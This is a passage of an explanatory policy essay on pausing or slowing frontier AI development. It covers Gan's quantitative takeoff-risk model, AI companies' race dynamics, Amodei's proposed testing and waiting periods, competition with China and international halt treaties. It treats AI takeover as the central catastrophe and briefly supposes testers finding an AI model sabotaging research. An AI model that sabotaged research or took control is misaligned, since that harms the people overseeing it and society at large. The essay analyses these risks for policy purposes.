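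The history of alignment research gives some support to the view that a pause adds little safety if researchers don't yet have capable models to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory and small examples. Much of that work has been of little use for today's models. A pause then might have added years of research without making AI much safer. Researchers in 2026 have far more capable models to study, so this objection to a pause is weaker now.

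According to Gan, Bostrom also found that a later pause can be more valuable. In Gan's own model, the best time for a year-long pause is usually the start of the takeoff, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the early knowledge also becomes outdated. If productivity triples during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but pausing then instead of at the start only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

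In this model, waiting too long is much worse than starting too early. At full speed, half of the improvement in capability comes in the last three of the 18 months. By month 16, an ordinary pause adds more danger than it removes, because the existing AI system is already so dangerous and little of the later hazard is left to reduce. A government that aimed for the best moment could easily miss it, especially if companies took a few months to admit how far they had got.

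The AI Futures Project is confident that strong measures should begin at roughly the Automated Coder stage. Its members disagree about starting earlier. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all support trying milder measures now, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research, so that governments and companies would know how to go further.

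They also think waiting until the Automated Coder to slow development could fail, because the government might change its mind or people might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed a more dangerous one. But an early slowdown mostly adds time before the Automated Coder, when the risk is lower, and adds less time to the takeoff.

### Why companies don't slow down by themselves

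An AI company that slows down gives up much of its chance of beating its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Gan models this with three American companies that compete for a large commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. In the model, each company puts half its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three companies together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

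The companies would agree to that pace only if a rule bound all of them. If one company slowed down as much as the rule required, its two competitors would cut their share of capability research from 50% to 35%. The overall risk would fall from 75% to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would achieve.

The gap is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing competition for the prize would also close less of the gap, 69% compared with 91% in the more dangerous case. These shares depend on the order of the calculation. They fall to 20% and 39% if Gan first makes each company bear the full risk it creates and then removes the competition.

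Gan chose the strength of competition to make the model reproduce a 50% share for capability research, rather than measuring it from company behavior. The finding that companies race too fast is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much too fast. A shared rule lasting 69 months would also give foreign competitors several extra years to catch up.

Companies' voluntary promises have so far not included limits on how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, independent outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development.

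In Gan's model, such an agreement could still lower the risk if it led to more safety research. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But companies would also race faster, raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. A common rule on speed with the same amount of safety research would lower the risk to about 4%.

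Gan finds that companies would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead by working faster. The slowdown depends on complete publication, which no company now practices and which would give foreign competitors the findings too.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei has asked for limits on everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, he argued that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research into how models work. He thinks present models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but points out that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

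In a second essay in November, Amodei turned this into proposals for legislation. Besides the outside testing he had called for in June, he wants mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, replied that Amodei's measures did far too little. The waiting period does look short compared with the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests for a similar rule. In Gan's model, delaying progress by a year would require companies to do their research with AI models 21 months old, and would lower the risk only from 75% to 68%.

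This comparison is somewhat unfair to Amodei, because Gan's model assumes that people learn nothing specific from testing a new AI model before they use it. If testers found during a 60-day wait that an AI model was sabotaging research, and the government then blocked its use, the benefit could be much greater than that of two months of ordinary safety research. The wait by itself would add little time, so its value depends on good tests and on someone having the power to act on the results.

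### What if China catches up?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China or another country would take the lead. Christiano worried in 2023 that a pause only in the West would push development to countries with weaker rules. He also thought that if the world kept making more computing hardware during the pause, development could go faster afterwards.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could keep its lead over China through a limited slowdown. It puts that lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take around a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese companies now learn from the answers of American models and use methods that Americans discover. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

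The AI Futures Project thinks it is possible that slowing down while quickly improving security would leave the United States further ahead of China when AI becomes superhuman. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards.

These replies are plausible, but the estimate of one year matters a lot. If the United States could delay by only six months, the minimum productivity of safety research in Gan's model would rise from 57% to about 72% of the assumed value. The government would also have to know how close China was, and Chinese companies might hide their best models. Without good intelligence, it could end the slowdown too early out of fear, or too late.

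Slowing down could backfire if it let a rival overtake. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk that American AI takes over from 75% to 40%, but creates some chance that a Chinese company overtakes and goes through its own takeoff, with a 75% risk. If the two risks are independent, slowing down reduces the total risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below about 78%. If full speed instead carries a 10% risk, slowing down halves it, and the Chinese takeoff carries a 10% risk, the chance of being overtaken has to be below about 53%.

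That calculation treats a takeover by AI as the only bad outcome. Someone who thinks Chinese control of the most powerful AI would itself be a disaster should accept a much smaller chance of China overtaking the US. China might also respond to an American slowdown by adopting similar rules, since it has its own reasons to want AI under control, or it might see the slowdown as its best opportunity to get ahead.

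### An international halt

An agreement that included China could provide years and possibly decades of extra time, while the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the US alone could provide at most about a year. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement, which countries would reach before passing strict rules of their own. The project now thinks starting with domestic rules may be more practical, since the US government can act without waiting for another country to agree.

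Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause AI development only once their AI safety institutes judged that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Countries may be more willing to sign this than an immediate halt, because those that expect AI to remain safe would expect to give up nothing. But the treaty would depend on the institutes' judgment. They would need access to models that companies use only internally, and governments would have to accept their verdict when stopping was most expensive.

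Any international halt needs a way to catch cheating. Independent auditors and whistleblower protections might be enough to check American companies, but governments have more ways to hide a project. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends developing monitoring equipment for data centers and preventing countries from stockpiling unregistered chips. If governments agreed to stop before these measures were in place, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time.

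A long halt could also increase the danger if it broke down. By then, countries might have huge amounts of unused computing power, which would let AI advance very quickly once development resumed. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Christiano's ideal pause would avoid much of the problem by also stopping production of some kinds of hardware. *AI 2040* instead proposes that countries be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement collapses, so that none could gain by leaving first.
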